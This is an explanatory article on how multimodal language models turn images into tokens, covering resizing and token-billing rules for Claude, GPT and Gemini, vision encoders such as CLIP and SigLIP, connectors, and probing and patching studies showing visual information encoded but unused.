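# How multimodal AI models process images, video and sound

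## What is a multimodal model, and how can we find out what it sees?

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images, video or sound as input as well as text. For example, a user can send it a photograph with a question, and it writes an answer. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models do this with still pictures, and so do many open-weight models, whose trained networks anyone can download. The part of the system that writes the answer works on a sequence of vectors that earlier steps computed from pieces of the picture, not on the picture file itself. Claims about what multimodal models see are therefore claims about what those vectors contain and how much the answer depends on them.

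### Tokens, vectors, layers and attention

A language model works on a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Inside the model, each token is a vector, a list of usually a few thousand numbers. A text token's starting vector, called its embedding, comes from a lookup table with one row per vocabulary entry. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, explains that a single number in this list often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for a concept such as "bird" or "red" in a direction, which is a particular weighted combination of many of the numbers.

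Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer passes the whole sequence through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen, and each layer changes every vector by adding two updates to it:

new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

Attention moves information between positions. The layer computes a query q, a key k and a value from each token's vector. To update one position, it multiplies that position's query with the key of every position it may draw on, which gives a match score q·k/√d for each, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The update is essentially the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. In models that generate output from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The feed-forward update works on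 each position separately. Because layers add to a vector rather than replace it, information that an early layer adds can persist to the end of the stack even if no later layer uses it.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns these scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. Training on text adjusts the model's weights so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. A model trained on enough text about birds will therefore give "2" a high probability after a question about how many legs an ostrich has, with or without a photograph. A guess based on the question and general knowledge is called the model's language prior.

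### How a picture joins the sequence

The usual design has three parts. A vision encoder, which is a separate neural network, divides the image into small square patches and turns them into vectors. A connector, usually a small network, converts these vectors to the size and format that the language model expects. The language model then receives the results, the image tokens, in one sequence with the embeddings of the text. In the notation of Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, lightly simplified:

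x = [p₁, …, pₘ, e₁, …, eₙ], where pᵢ = proj(vᵢ)

Here vᵢ is a vector from the encoder, proj is the connector, pᵢ is an image token and e₁ to eₙ are the text embeddings. The same layers then process both image and text tokens.

A language model trained on text can produce passable descriptions of pictures without any change to its own weights, if a connector is trained to link it to a vision encoder. Krojer and colleagues paired three language models with three vision encoders, left all of them unchanged, and trained only a three-layer connector for each of the nine pairs, using ordinary next-token prediction on image captions. An automatic judge gave the resulting captions 6.0 out of 10 on average, against 8.5 for Qwen2-VL-7B, a finished multimodal model. Some newer models, called encoder-free, leave out the separate encoder and pass lightly transformed pixels to the language model.

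### Why "does it see the pixels?" is several questions

"Seeing" can refer to at least four things: which data enter the model, what its internal vectors contain, what its answer depends on, and whether all this amounts to understanding. Descriptions of the same pipeline can therefore sound opposed without conflicting. Nulli's step-by-step tutorial, *De-mystifying Multimodal Learning*, ends by saying that engineers have "effectively given the LLM a pair of eyes", while Anthropic's developer guide, *Vision*, says that Claude "processes images in patches instead of pixels".

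*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) has an example that shows how input, internal content and dependence differ. Someone edits a photograph of an ostrich so that the bird has three legs, then asks the model, "How many legs does this animal have?" The question about input is whether the extra leg remains in the picture after resizing. The question about internal content is whether any vector inside the model differs between three legs and two. The question about dependence is whether the number the model writes changes when the leg is added.

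Understanding is harder to define, since people use the word for different things and no single experiment would satisfy all of them. But part of it can be tested. A model that counts legs should give the right number for unusual animals as well as usual ones, while a model that only recalls how many legs ostriches normally have will fail on the edited photograph.

The questions also build on one another. If resizing has erased the third leg, the answer cannot depend on it, though it could still be right by chance. Finding that the leg survived resizing doesn't show that the vectors encode it or that the answer depends on it.

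### Three kinds of evidence

Documentation of a model's input shows what information the model could have used. Anthropic states that Claude receives no metadata from an image file and only the first frame of an animated image, and that images above a size limit are shrunk. These facts help rule out explanations. For example, if Claude correctly names the year of a photograph, it did not get the year from the date the camera stored in the file's metadata. But this documentation covers only what enters the model, so finding out what happens to the input after that requires other methods.

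Researchers can read a model's internal vectors with a probe, which is a simple classifier. They run the model on many inputs, save the vectors from one layer and label each vector with the property of interest (say, the number of legs). They train the probe on some of the labeled vectors and test it on the rest. The simplest probe computes a score for each label using Wh + b, where h is the saved vector and W and b are learned in training, and chooses the label with the highest score.

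A high test score does not always show that the information was in the vectors, because the probe itself can learn things. *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method by Belinkov (2021), describes a check that Hewitt and Liang devised. They gave the probe random labels, which it can only memorise, and subtracted its accuracy on these from its accuracy on the real ones. The difference tended to be large for linear probes and small for more complex ones. A good score from a simple probe is therefore better evidence that the information was in the vectors than a good score from a complex one.

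Nearest-neighbour methods need no training. The researcher compares a vector from the model with a store of reference vectors whose meaning is known, and uses the labels of the closest ones as a description. The store may be the model's own vocabulary table. Krojer and colleagues instead ran about three million captions through the language model and stored the vectors it computed for the words in context. In one of their examples, the closest match to an image token from a picture of a building was the word "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories. The caption vectors gave sensible descriptions for far more image tokens than the vocabulary did, so a token may look meaningless only because it was compared with unsuitable vectors. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that a probe's failure to find a property does not prove that the property is missing.

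These methods show what information a researcher can extract from a vector, but they don't establish that the model uses that information. Belinkov cites an experiment on text models by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy. They built training data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still sometimes predict the property from the trained model's vectors.

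To find out what the output depends on, researchers need an intervention, a deliberate change followed by a look at the result. The plainest one edits the picture. Others act on the vectors. A method from *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes the direction w that a probe has found:

h′ = h − ((h·w)/(w·w)) w

The new vector h′ is the old one without its component along w. If the model now does worse at its task, the removed information probably mattered. But Barez and colleagues point out that the model may perform as well as before because it keeps a second copy of the information elsewhere, or perform worse because the removal damaged something else that lay along the same direction. Another intervention, activation patching, copies a vector from a run on one input into a run on a different input. If the answer moves toward the answer for the first input, the copied vector carried information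 that the model uses, at least at that layer and position and for inputs of that type.

### Information can be present and still go unused

The three-legged ostrich belongs to a set of 197 picture pairs. Each pair has a normal picture and an edited version, with the same question for both. Zhou and colleagues gave them to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open-weight model. It answered correctly for 138 of the normal pictures and 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the same number for both pictures. We can't tell from its answers alone whether the model registered the change.

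The vectors often seem to contain the true count even when the model answers with the familiar one. The researchers trained a probe for each layer to predict the count, from 1 to 9, from the vector at the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to write its answer. They then looked at edited pictures for which the model had given the familiar number. In 49.8% of these cases, and 62.5% for the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a probe at some intermediate layer put more than half of its probability on the true count. In later layers, the probes' predictions shifted to the familiar count. Because the probes were not linear, they may have computed part of the count themselves, but the researchers included only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on examples it had not seen.

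Patching showed at which layers the information began to affect the answer. Zhou and colleagues ran the 3B model on the normal picture and replaced the last position's vector, at one layer, with its counterpart from the edited picture. They measured the effect as the change in the gap between the scores for the true and the familiar count. The effect was almost zero in the middle layers, rose from 0.067 to 0.223 at layer 27 of 36, and reached only 0.301 by the last layer. A large effect was unlikely, since the model usually gave the wrong answer on the edited picture too. So in roughly half of the failures, the true count was readable inside the model, but the familiar count still scored higher. The probes don't show whether the model also represented the true count in the other half.

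Counting legs on doctored animals is an extreme test, because the prior is so strong. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) used ordinary photographs and questions about the colour, material or shape of an object. They estimate that evidence for the right answer was present in 84.4% of the errors of LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% of those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two open-weight models. Their cautious lower bounds, which rest on an assumption about how the probe behaves when the picture gets clearer or noisier, are 77.5% and 61.0%.

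They also increased the attention from text tokens to the part of the image containing the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found the evidence, and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis. But about three quarters of the errors in the first group remained, so either the model needs more than extra attention to the right region, or the probe overstated how much evidence the model could have used.

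### What the companies disclose

Probing and patching require access to a model's internal vectors, which outsiders do not have for the leading commercial models. The companies do publish in detail how they count image tokens, because customers pay by the token. Anthropic counts one token for each block of 28 by 28 pixels. OpenAI's *Images and vision* gives a rule with blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, and for some models the company then multiplies the result. In the example in OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels is divided into 1,024 patches and billed as 1,229 tokens. The billed number is used for pricing and is not a count of the positions that the picture takes up in the model's sequence.

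Developers disclose much less about the networks behind these rules. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI got no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes its components and architecture. Companies that release their models' weights aren't necessarily open in other respects, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all ranked in the lower half. But anyone who has the weights can measure what the developer hasn't described.

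This is why most of the evidence about internal vectors comes from open-weight models, often small ones. The experiments above used models with roughly three to eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Outsiders cannot directly check whether the newest Claude or GPT models leave as much visual information unused. They can, however, edit a picture, send both versions and compare the answers. If the answer stays the same when it should have changed, the model did not make proper use of the edited detail, but the test does not show whether that detail was missing from its vectors or present but unused.

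## How is an image cut into tokens, and what is lost on the way?

Preprocessing turns an image file into a grid of patches. If a detail is lost in this step, such as the third leg in an edited picture of an ostrich, it can't affect the model's answer. Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules that let anyone work out what happens to a given file, while Google publishes only a token budget.

A screenshot of a full-HD screen is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. The screenshot contains 1,920 × 1,080 × 3 = 6,220,800 colour values, which take up about 6.2 megabytes before compression.

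### Resizing and padding in Claude

Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the procedure for Claude, including code that reproduces it. An image of width w and height h costs

tokens = ⌈w/28⌉ × ⌈h/28⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, because a partly filled patch at the edge still takes a whole token. Each model has a limit on the length of a side and a limit on the number of tokens. On the standard tier both limits happen to be 1,568. On the high-resolution tier, which covers Claude 4.7 and later models, they are 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens. If an image breaks either limit, the software shrinks it to the largest size with the same proportions that satisfies both.

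At full size the screenshot needs 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens, too many for the standard tier. Shrinking it until the longer side meets the edge limit gives 1,568 by 882 pixels, which is still too many at 56 × 32 = 1,792 tokens. The largest size that fits is 1,456 by 819 pixels, which needs 52 × 30 = 1,560 tokens. One more pixel of width would add a 53rd column of patches and bring the total to 1,590.

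The software then adds blank pixels at the right and bottom, without removing any of the image, until both sides are multiples of 28. The shrunken screenshot gets 21 blank rows, which bring its height to 840. On the high-resolution tier, the screenshot keeps its full size and gets 12 blank columns and 12 blank rows.

The token limit can require shrinking an image even when both sides are well within the edge limit. In Anthropic's example, an A4 page scanned at 1,075 by 1,520 pixels would use 2,145 tokens, so the standard tier reduces it to 924 by 1,307.

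On the standard tier, the screenshot loses 42% of its pixels. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels together, which removes the finest patterns first. Along each side, the smaller image has 0.76 pixels for each original one, and an image needs at least two pixels for each repeat of a pattern. It therefore can't show patterns that repeat more often than every 2.6 original pixels. Black and white lines one pixel wide, which repeat every two pixels, turn into grey or into a false, coarser pattern, and no later step can recover them from the smaller image.

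Screenshots from larger screens lose a much greater share of their pixels. A 4K screenshot (3,840 by 2,160 pixels) is also reduced to 1,456 by 819 on the standard tier, which keeps 14% of its pixels. The high-resolution tier reduces it to 2,576 by 1,449, which keeps 45%. When Anthropic introduced the higher limit with Claude Opus 4.7, it named dense screenshots and complex diagrams among the uses that needed it.

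### The rules for GPT and Gemini

By default, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra keeps an image at its original size unless a side is longer than 65,535 pixels. The screenshot needs 60 × 34 = 2,040 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and the bottom row extends 8 pixels below the picture. OpenAI multiplies this count by 1.2 and bills 2,448 tokens.

Developers can choose a lower level of detail. At the "low" setting, GPT-6 Astra's software fits the image into a square of 512 by 512 pixels. The screenshot shrinks to 512 by 288, or 7% of its original pixel count, and takes 144 patches.

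Very large images run into a different limit, because the software rejects any image that still needs more than 30,000 patches after resizing. In an example from OpenAI, a picture of 6,000 by 6,000 pixels sent to GPT-5.6 would need 35,344 patches at original detail, so the request fails. The "high" setting reduces the picture to 2,500 patches but keeps only about 7% of the pixels.

Older OpenAI models use a coarser method. For GPT-4o, the software shrinks an image until its shorter side is at most 768 pixels, then counts the 512 by 512 pixel squares needed to cover it. The screenshot shrinks to 1,365 by 768 pixels, about half the original pixel count, and needs six squares. A test of fine detail on GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-6 Astra would perform, because GPT-6 Astra receives the same file at full size.

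For Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, Google's *Media resolution* lists an approximate maximum of 280, 560, 1,120 or 2,240 tokens per image, depending on the setting, but gives no patch size. The default is 1,120. If the screenshot uses all 1,120 tokens, each one covers about 1,850 original pixels, equal to a 43-by-43 square. At the highest setting, which Google recommends for tasks such as operating a computer, the square shrinks to about 30 by 30. The page doesn't specify how much of this reduction comes from resizing and how much from later steps.

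| Model and setting | Screenshot after resizing | Patches | Billed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, standard tier | 1,456 × 819 | 52 × 30 = 1,560 | 1,560 |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | 1,920 × 1,080 | 69 × 39 = 2,691 | 2,691 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 1,920 × 1,080 | 60 × 34 = 2,040 | 2,448 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 512 × 288 | 16 × 9 = 144 | 173 |
| GPT-4o, high detail | 1,365 × 768 | 6 squares of 512 × 512 | 1,105 |
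| Gemini 4, default | not published | not published | about 1,120 |
| Gemini 4, ultra high | not published | not published | about 2,240 |

### Why billed tokens are a poor guide to what the model holds

The last column lists billed tokens, which are a unit of pricing, so it doesn't rank the models by how much they take in. OpenAI covers the screenshot with 2,040 patches for both GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-6 Astra, but bills 3,305 tokens for the first and 2,448 for the second because their multipliers differ.

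GPT-4o mini is a more extreme case. Under the published rules, the screenshot is billed as 36,835 tokens on this small model and 1,105 on GPT-4o, although both models resize it in the same way. The fixed base and the charge per square are both 33.3 times as high. A small model is unlikely to use 33 times as many vectors for the same picture, so the factor almost certainly adjusts the price.

The number of tokens billed can also differ from the number documented. *Incorrect Image Token Calculation Results in Overcharging*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that a 384 by 128 pixel image sent to a Gemini 2.0 model was billed as 1,032 tokens, four times the documented 258.

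Even without a multiplier, the patch count may differ from the number of vectors the language model reads, because an encoder can merge neighbouring patches or add vectors that don't correspond to any patch. The published rules for commercial models don't show whether their encoders do either.

### What happens to small text

Suppose the screenshot has a line of text with lower-case letters 10 pixels high and strokes one pixel wide. On Claude's standard tier, the letters shrink to 7.6 pixels and the strokes to three quarters of a pixel, so dark strokes blend with the light background. Most text this size should still be readable. At GPT-6 Astra's low setting, the letters are 2.7 pixels high, and the gap that distinguishes an "e" from a "c" is lost.

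A model may still output the right word, since a language prior can fill in "invoice" from a few blurred shapes and the surrounding words. It can't fill in a serial number that way, so random strings are a better test than ordinary sentences of whether small text survived.

Compression can do similar damage before the file is sent. Anthropic warns that heavy JPEG compression makes text hard to read, especially when someone has saved the file several times. This damage doesn't change the number of patches or tokens, because a badly compressed screenshot has the same dimensions as a clean one.

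Keeping every pixel isn't always enough either. OpenAI advises users to enlarge small text, although enlarging a picture adds no information to it. This may help because one patch of 32 by 32 pixels can contain a dozen letters of the 10-pixel text, which all have to share that patch's vectors. If the user enlarges the text to three times its size, each letter fills most of its own patch. The advice isn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that some detail is lost after resizing, when the model converts patches to vectors.

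### Why coordinates drift

Programs that operate a computer ask the model where to click, and here resizing causes errors that have nothing to do with perception. Claude gives positions in pixels of the resized image. Suppose the centre of a button lies at x = 1,600 and y = 900 in the original screenshot. On the standard tier the same point lies at

x = 1,600 × 1,456/1,920 ≈ 1,213 and y = 900 × 819/1,080 ≈ 683

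A program that clicks at (1,213, 683) on the real screen misses the button by 387 pixels horizontally and 217 vertically, even though the model located it correctly. The program has to multiply the coordinates by 1,920/1,456 before clicking.

Using the wrong image size in this conversion also misplaces the click. Assuming that the image shrank to the edge limit, 1,568 by 882, puts the click 114 pixels too far left. Dividing by the padded height of 840 instead of 819 puts it about 22 pixels too high. On the high-resolution tier, the screenshot keeps its size, so no conversion is needed. A developer who switches between tiers without changing the code will introduce an error that looks like a change in the model's visual accuracy.

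Anthropic offers a setting that makes the system reject an oversized image instead of shrinking it. When a program returns an oversized screenshot through the company's computer or browser use tools, the system rejects it.

The model's answer can be inexact even when the arithmetic is correct. Anthropic calls Claude's coordinates approximate, and OpenAI says its models struggle with tasks that need precise positions, such as reading a chessboard. But a misplaced click is evidence of this weakness only if the coordinates were applied to the image they refer to.

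### Discrete image codes

Image tokens are usually continuous, meaning that the numbers in them can take any value. The alternative is to represent each part of the image by the number of an entry in a fixed, learned list of vectors, called a codebook. The image then becomes a sequence of whole numbers, much as text becomes a sequence of word pieces.

An encoder first computes a vector z for each region of the image. The codebook contains K vectors, e₁ to e_K. The system picks the nearest one:

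k = argmin ‖z − e_k‖

This means choosing the k for which e_k is closest to z. The language model receives only the number k and looks up an embedding for it, as it would for a word.

A toy codebook has three entries, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The vectors (0.8, 0.3) and (0.9, −0.2) are both closest to the second entry, so both become code 2. Any difference between the two regions of the picture they represent is lost.

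Training shapes the codebook so that such collisions do little harm. In the method that van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu introduced in 2017, a second network, the decoder, rebuilds the picture from the codes. Training reduces the errors in the rebuilt picture and pulls the encoder's vectors and their nearest codebook entries toward each other. Differences that matter little for the rebuilt picture tend to be lost.

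Chameleon, a family of models Meta researchers published in 2024, used this design to read and produce images. Its tokenizer turned a 512 × 512 pixel picture into 1,024 codes from a codebook of 8,192 entries. Each code takes log₂ 8,192 = 13 bits, so the whole picture came to 1,024 × 13 = 13,312 bits, less than 1.7 kilobytes. The raw picture has 512 × 512 × 3 × 8 = 6,291,456 bits, about 473 times as many.

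The ratio overstates the loss, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other and ordinary image files also take far fewer bits than the raw values. But 13 bits is very little for a 16-by-16-pixel area that contains several small letters. Chameleon's developers reported that their tokenizer was bad at reconstructing images with a lot of text, which limited how well the models could read.

Continuous tokens have no comparably low limit on how much information they can hold. A vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 65,536 bits, while the colour values in a patch of 28 by 28 pixels take up 18,816. The vector could in principle hold the whole patch, though a vision encoder does not necessarily preserve all of it.

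Codes are useful mainly because they let one model write pictures in the same way as text. The codebook extends the vocabulary from which the model picks its next token. A model that only reads pictures never has to predict an image token, so it would lose image detail by using codes and gain little. Open-weight models that only read pictures, such as the Qwen-VL series, use continuous tokens, as do encoder-free models.

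Models that also produce pictures differ in how they represent them. Emu3, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in 2024, uses codes for both reading and writing pictures, but more of them than Chameleon: 4,096 per picture of 512 by 512 pixels, from a codebook of 32,768. That comes to 61,440 bits, 4.6 times Chameleon's figure, but makes the sequence four times as long. DeepSeek's Janus, from the same year, reads pictures as continuous vectors and writes them as codes. Its developers argued that answering questions requires information about what a picture shows, while drawing requires fine spatial detail, and that a single encoder does one of these jobs well only by doing the other worse.

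The guides for Claude, GPT and Gemini explain how image tokens are counted but don't specify their type. Anthropic states that Claude produces only text, so the main argument for codes doesn't apply to it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a separate GPT Image model to make pictures.

### Cropping, zooming and code that reads pixels

A model that can run tools on the original file can crop a region and receive it as a new image. Suppose the small text lies in an area of 400 by 300 pixels, which shrank to about 303 by 228 in the standard-tier version of the screenshot. A crop from the original restores all 400 by 300 pixels and takes only 15 × 11 = 165 tokens. Enlarged to three times the width and height, the crop takes 43 × 33 = 1,419 tokens, nearly as many as the entire screenshot did.

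A crop can therefore restore detail that resizing removed and give the same detail more tokens. On Claude's high-resolution tier, the screenshot keeps its full size, so only the second benefit applies.

In April 2025, OpenAI gave its o3 and o4-mini models the ability to crop, enlarge and rotate a user's picture while reasoning, according to *Thinking with images* (2025). They reached 95.7% on V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures. The announcement compares them with earlier models that also differed in other ways, so this score doesn't show how much these tools helped. OpenAI also reported that the models still made basic perception mistakes and that repeated attempts at the same problem could turn out differently.

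*Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) reports a gain of 5 to 10% on most vision benchmarks when Gemini 3 Flash could run code, compared with the same model without it. The model writes a short Python program that crops or marks the image, and the resulting image is added to its input. In one example, it counts the fingers on a hand by drawing a numbered box around each. The boxes let the model keep track of which fingers it has already counted, but they don't recover any lost pixels.

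The gains on technical charts are far larger. In September 2026 Anthropic published results on Chartography, a set of 100 tasks from Surge AI on specialised charts such as wind roses and contour maps. Each model ran five times without tools and five times with a cropping tool and the ability to run code on the image file.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% |
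| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |

The tools removed about three quarters of Fable 5.1's errors and narrowed the gap between the models from 13 percentage points to about 3. Anthropic didn't test the cropping tool and the code separately, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from a closer look and how much from calculation.

Code can read a chart without any closer look. Suppose the screenshot shows a blue curve, with the axis mark for 0 at pixel row 900 and the mark for 100 at row 200. A program searches the column above a given date for blue pixels and finds them at row 412. The value is

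100 × (900 − 412)/(900 − 200) ≈ 69.7

The program works on the file's original 6.2 million colour values, and the model receives its result as text. The model still needs to see the picture to work out which curve the question is about and where the axis marks are, but no image token has to contain the number 69.7 or even the exact height of the curve.

Tools can also help a model check its work. In the BenchCAD test, a model sees pictures of a mechanical part and writes a program that reproduces it. Anthropic measured how much the volume of the result overlapped with that of the real part, with 1 being a perfect match. Fable 5.1 scored 0.437 without tools and 0.843 with them. With tools, the model could render its attempt, compare it with the original pictures and correct the program, so part of the gain comes from repeated attempts.

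The claim that such systems never see pixels therefore needs qualifying. A language model that receives only image tokens has no access to the original colour values, but the same model with a code tool can look up any of them. Fable 5.1's 42.6% on Chartography is the more informative score for judging what image tokens contain, while the 86.2% is more relevant to someone who needs a number read off a chart and can let the model run code.

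## What does a vision encoder pass on to the language model?

Details that survive resizing can still be lost in the vision encoder or the connector. The encoder's training determines which properties of the picture its vectors record, and some connectors then compress those vectors.

### One patch in a vision transformer

Most current encoders are vision transformers. The LLaVA-1.5 models use one called CLIP ViT-L/14, whose patches measure 14 by 14 pixels. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches, each with 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. The encoder writes these values as one long list x, multiplies it by a learned matrix W and adds a vector p that stands for the patch's place in the grid:

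z = Wx + p

Without p, two patches with the same pixels would start with the same vector wherever they were in the picture.

The result z has 1,024 numbers, more than the 588 input values. For almost any matrix of this shape, one could compute the original pixels from z, so this step need not lose any information.

The vector then passes through a stack of layers with the same attention and feed-forward updates as in a language model, except that each patch can draw on every other patch, not only on earlier ones. A plain blue patch starts with much the same content whether it shows sky or a swimming pool, but by the last layer the vectors for the two cases can differ a great deal because the surroundings differ. The output describes the patch in its context and is no longer a copy of its pixels.

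The vectors' main content changes as they pass through the encoder. *VisualScratchpad* (2026), an analysis of CLIP, found mostly colours and simple patterns in the early layers, objects in the middle layers and whole scenes toward the end.

A vector can even stop representing its own patch. Fang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Let ViT Speak*, trained an encoder in which a few image tokens gathered information from all the others and came to summarize the whole picture. They reduced the effect with a learned gate that scales each attention update. Where this effect occurs, a heat map that assigns each output vector to the pixels at its position can mislead.

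### CLIP and SigLIP: learning from captions

OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on pictures and captions from the web. For a batch of N pairs, the encoders compute one vector xᵢ for each picture and one vector tⱼ for each caption, all scaled to length one. As Nulli sets out, the match score multiplies their similarity by a learned factor:

sᵢⱼ = e^τ (xᵢ · tⱼ)

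The loss, which training tries to lower, is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for picture i, and the second is the probability of picking the right picture for caption i.

Suppose a batch has two pairs, the factor e^τ is 10, and the similarities are:

| | "a dog on a lawn" | "a bicycle by a wall" |
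|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Bicycle photo | 0.12 | 0.28 |

The model matches the dog photo to its own caption with probability e³/(e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.88 and the bicycle photo to its own with probability 0.83. It matches each caption to the right photo with probability 0.86. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these four probabilities, about 0.15.

The encoder could reach this loss without recording which way the dog faces. Suppose the second photo were instead a mirrored copy of the dog photo, and the captions were "dog facing left" and "dog facing right". If both photos had the same vector, each caption would match them equally well, and the loss couldn't fall below log 2 ≈ 0.69. Training on this batch would push the two vectors apart. But random batches of web pictures seldom contain two photos whose captions differ only in such a detail.

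The loss also uses a single summary vector for each picture, while multimodal models usually take the patch vectors. Training shapes those only indirectly.

Google's SigLIP (2023) treats every combination of picture and caption as a separate yes-or-no decision:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( yᵢⱼ (e^τ xᵢ · tⱼ + b) )

Here yᵢⱼ is 1 if the caption belongs to the picture and −1 otherwise, b is a learned number, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u). This change makes training more stable and no longer dependent on the batch size, according to *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026), but the captions still leave out the same information.

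SigLIP 2 (2025) also trains the encoder to support caption writing, predict the content of hidden parts of a picture, and give consistent outputs for different views of the same picture. The last two tasks need no text and train the patch vectors more directly.

### Training without text, and training by writing

The task with different views comes from DINO, which Meta researchers introduced in 2021. Two copies of a network, the student and the teacher, receive different crops of one picture. Each outputs probabilities over a set of categories that have no names and that emerge during training. The loss is

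L = −Σₖ p_teacher(k) log p_student(k)

Training adjusts the student's weights to lower this loss, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. A property that helps match the two crops can therefore shape the vectors even if nobody would mention it in a caption. But this training doesn't relate the vectors to words.

Fang and colleagues went the other way in 2026 and trained an encoder by having it write. In their method, GenLIP, a single transformer reads the patches v₀ to v_M and predicts the caption one token at a time:

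L = −Σₖ log P(tₖ | v₀, …, v_M, t₀, …, tₖ₋₁)

Every token of a caption adds to this loss, including words like "two" and "left", while CLIP reduces the whole caption to one vector. After training, the text parts are dropped and the transformer serves as an encoder.

The data and resolution mattered as well as the objective. GenLIP trained first on 8 billion samples at 224 by 224 pixels, then on 39 million larger pictures with long captions. The second stage raised the smallest version's score on OCRBench, a test of reading text, from 28.9 to 51.1. Its score on GQA, a test of general questions about pictures, stayed at about 42. GenLIP beat SigLIP on most tests when both were trained on the same 2 billion samples, so its advantage doesn't come only from different data.

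### What the connector may discard

The connector determines how many vectors the language model receives. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared three open-weight models that have different designs but all start from 576 patch vectors.

| Model | Connector | From the encoder | To the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | two-layer network | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 |
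| Qwen2.5-VL | patch merger | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 |
| Idefics2 | resampler | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 |

LLaVA's connector converts each patch's vector separately into one longer vector, so it doesn't have to discard any information. A single linear layer works the same way.

Pooling combines neighbouring patches. The simplest form averages them, which loses where a feature was within the group. If a feature for "red" is 1 in one of four patches and 0 in the other three, the average is 0.25 whichever patch was red. Qwen2.5-VL's merger instead joins the four patches' vectors end to end, giving 5,120 numbers, which a small network reduces to 3,584. The result can preserve which patch was red, but doing so leaves less capacity for other information.

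A resampler has a fixed set of learned queries, 64 in this case, and each produces a weighted mix of all the patch vectors. The output has 40% as many numbers as the input. The queries are the same for every request, so the compression is the same whether the user asks about the weather or a serial number.

Other models, such as Llama 3.2, use cross-attention instead of putting the image vectors into the text sequence. Some of the language model's layers have an extra attention step, in which text tokens supply the queries and the image vectors supply the keys and values. The list of image vectors doesn't need to be shortened, and the question can affect how much weight each one gets. But image information can enter the language model only at the layers with this extra step.

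Most connectors take the output of one late encoder layer. Qwen3-VL also takes vectors from earlier encoder layers, which carry finer detail, and adds them to the image tokens in the language model's first few layers.

Measuring what connectors lose has proved difficult. Li and colleagues checked whether pictures with similar vectors before the connector still had similar vectors after it. For LLaVA, at most 62% of a picture's nearest neighbours stayed the same, and for Qwen2.5-VL only about 10% did. Yet when they used the vectors to search a set of bird photos for the same species, the share of searches with a correct match in the top five rose from 12% before the connector to 26% after it for Qwen2.5-VL, and fell from 22% to 17% for LLaVA. A connector can therefore change a picture's neighbours by reorganising information as well as by losing it.

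They also trained networks to recover the encoder's vectors from the connector's output. The average error was 0.09 for LLaVA, 0.80 for Idefics2 and 1.07 for Qwen2.5-VL. The connectors can't be ranked by these figures, because LLaVA's recovery network was a simpler type than the other two. When the researchers used a transformer for LLaVA as well, the error on one dataset rose from 0.05 to 0.24, although the connector was the same.

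Comparisons within one model are more informative. LLaVA made more mistakes on questions from blind users when the patches containing the answer were hard to recover. In one photo, it misread the fifth number, 8, as "18", and patches showing that number were among the ten hardest to recover.

### Pairs of pictures that CLIP confuses

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for visibly different pictures that CLIP maps close together. They took pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP ViT-L/14 and below 0.6 in DINOv2, a later version of DINO. From these they built MMVP, a test with 150 pairs and 300 simple questions, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so guessing gives 25%.

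People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, so they got both questions right in at least 91% of the pairs. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below chance. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP encoders, tended to fail on the same kinds of detail as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7 across nine categories. This fits the idea that the encoder limits the whole system, though nine categories are few for a correlation.

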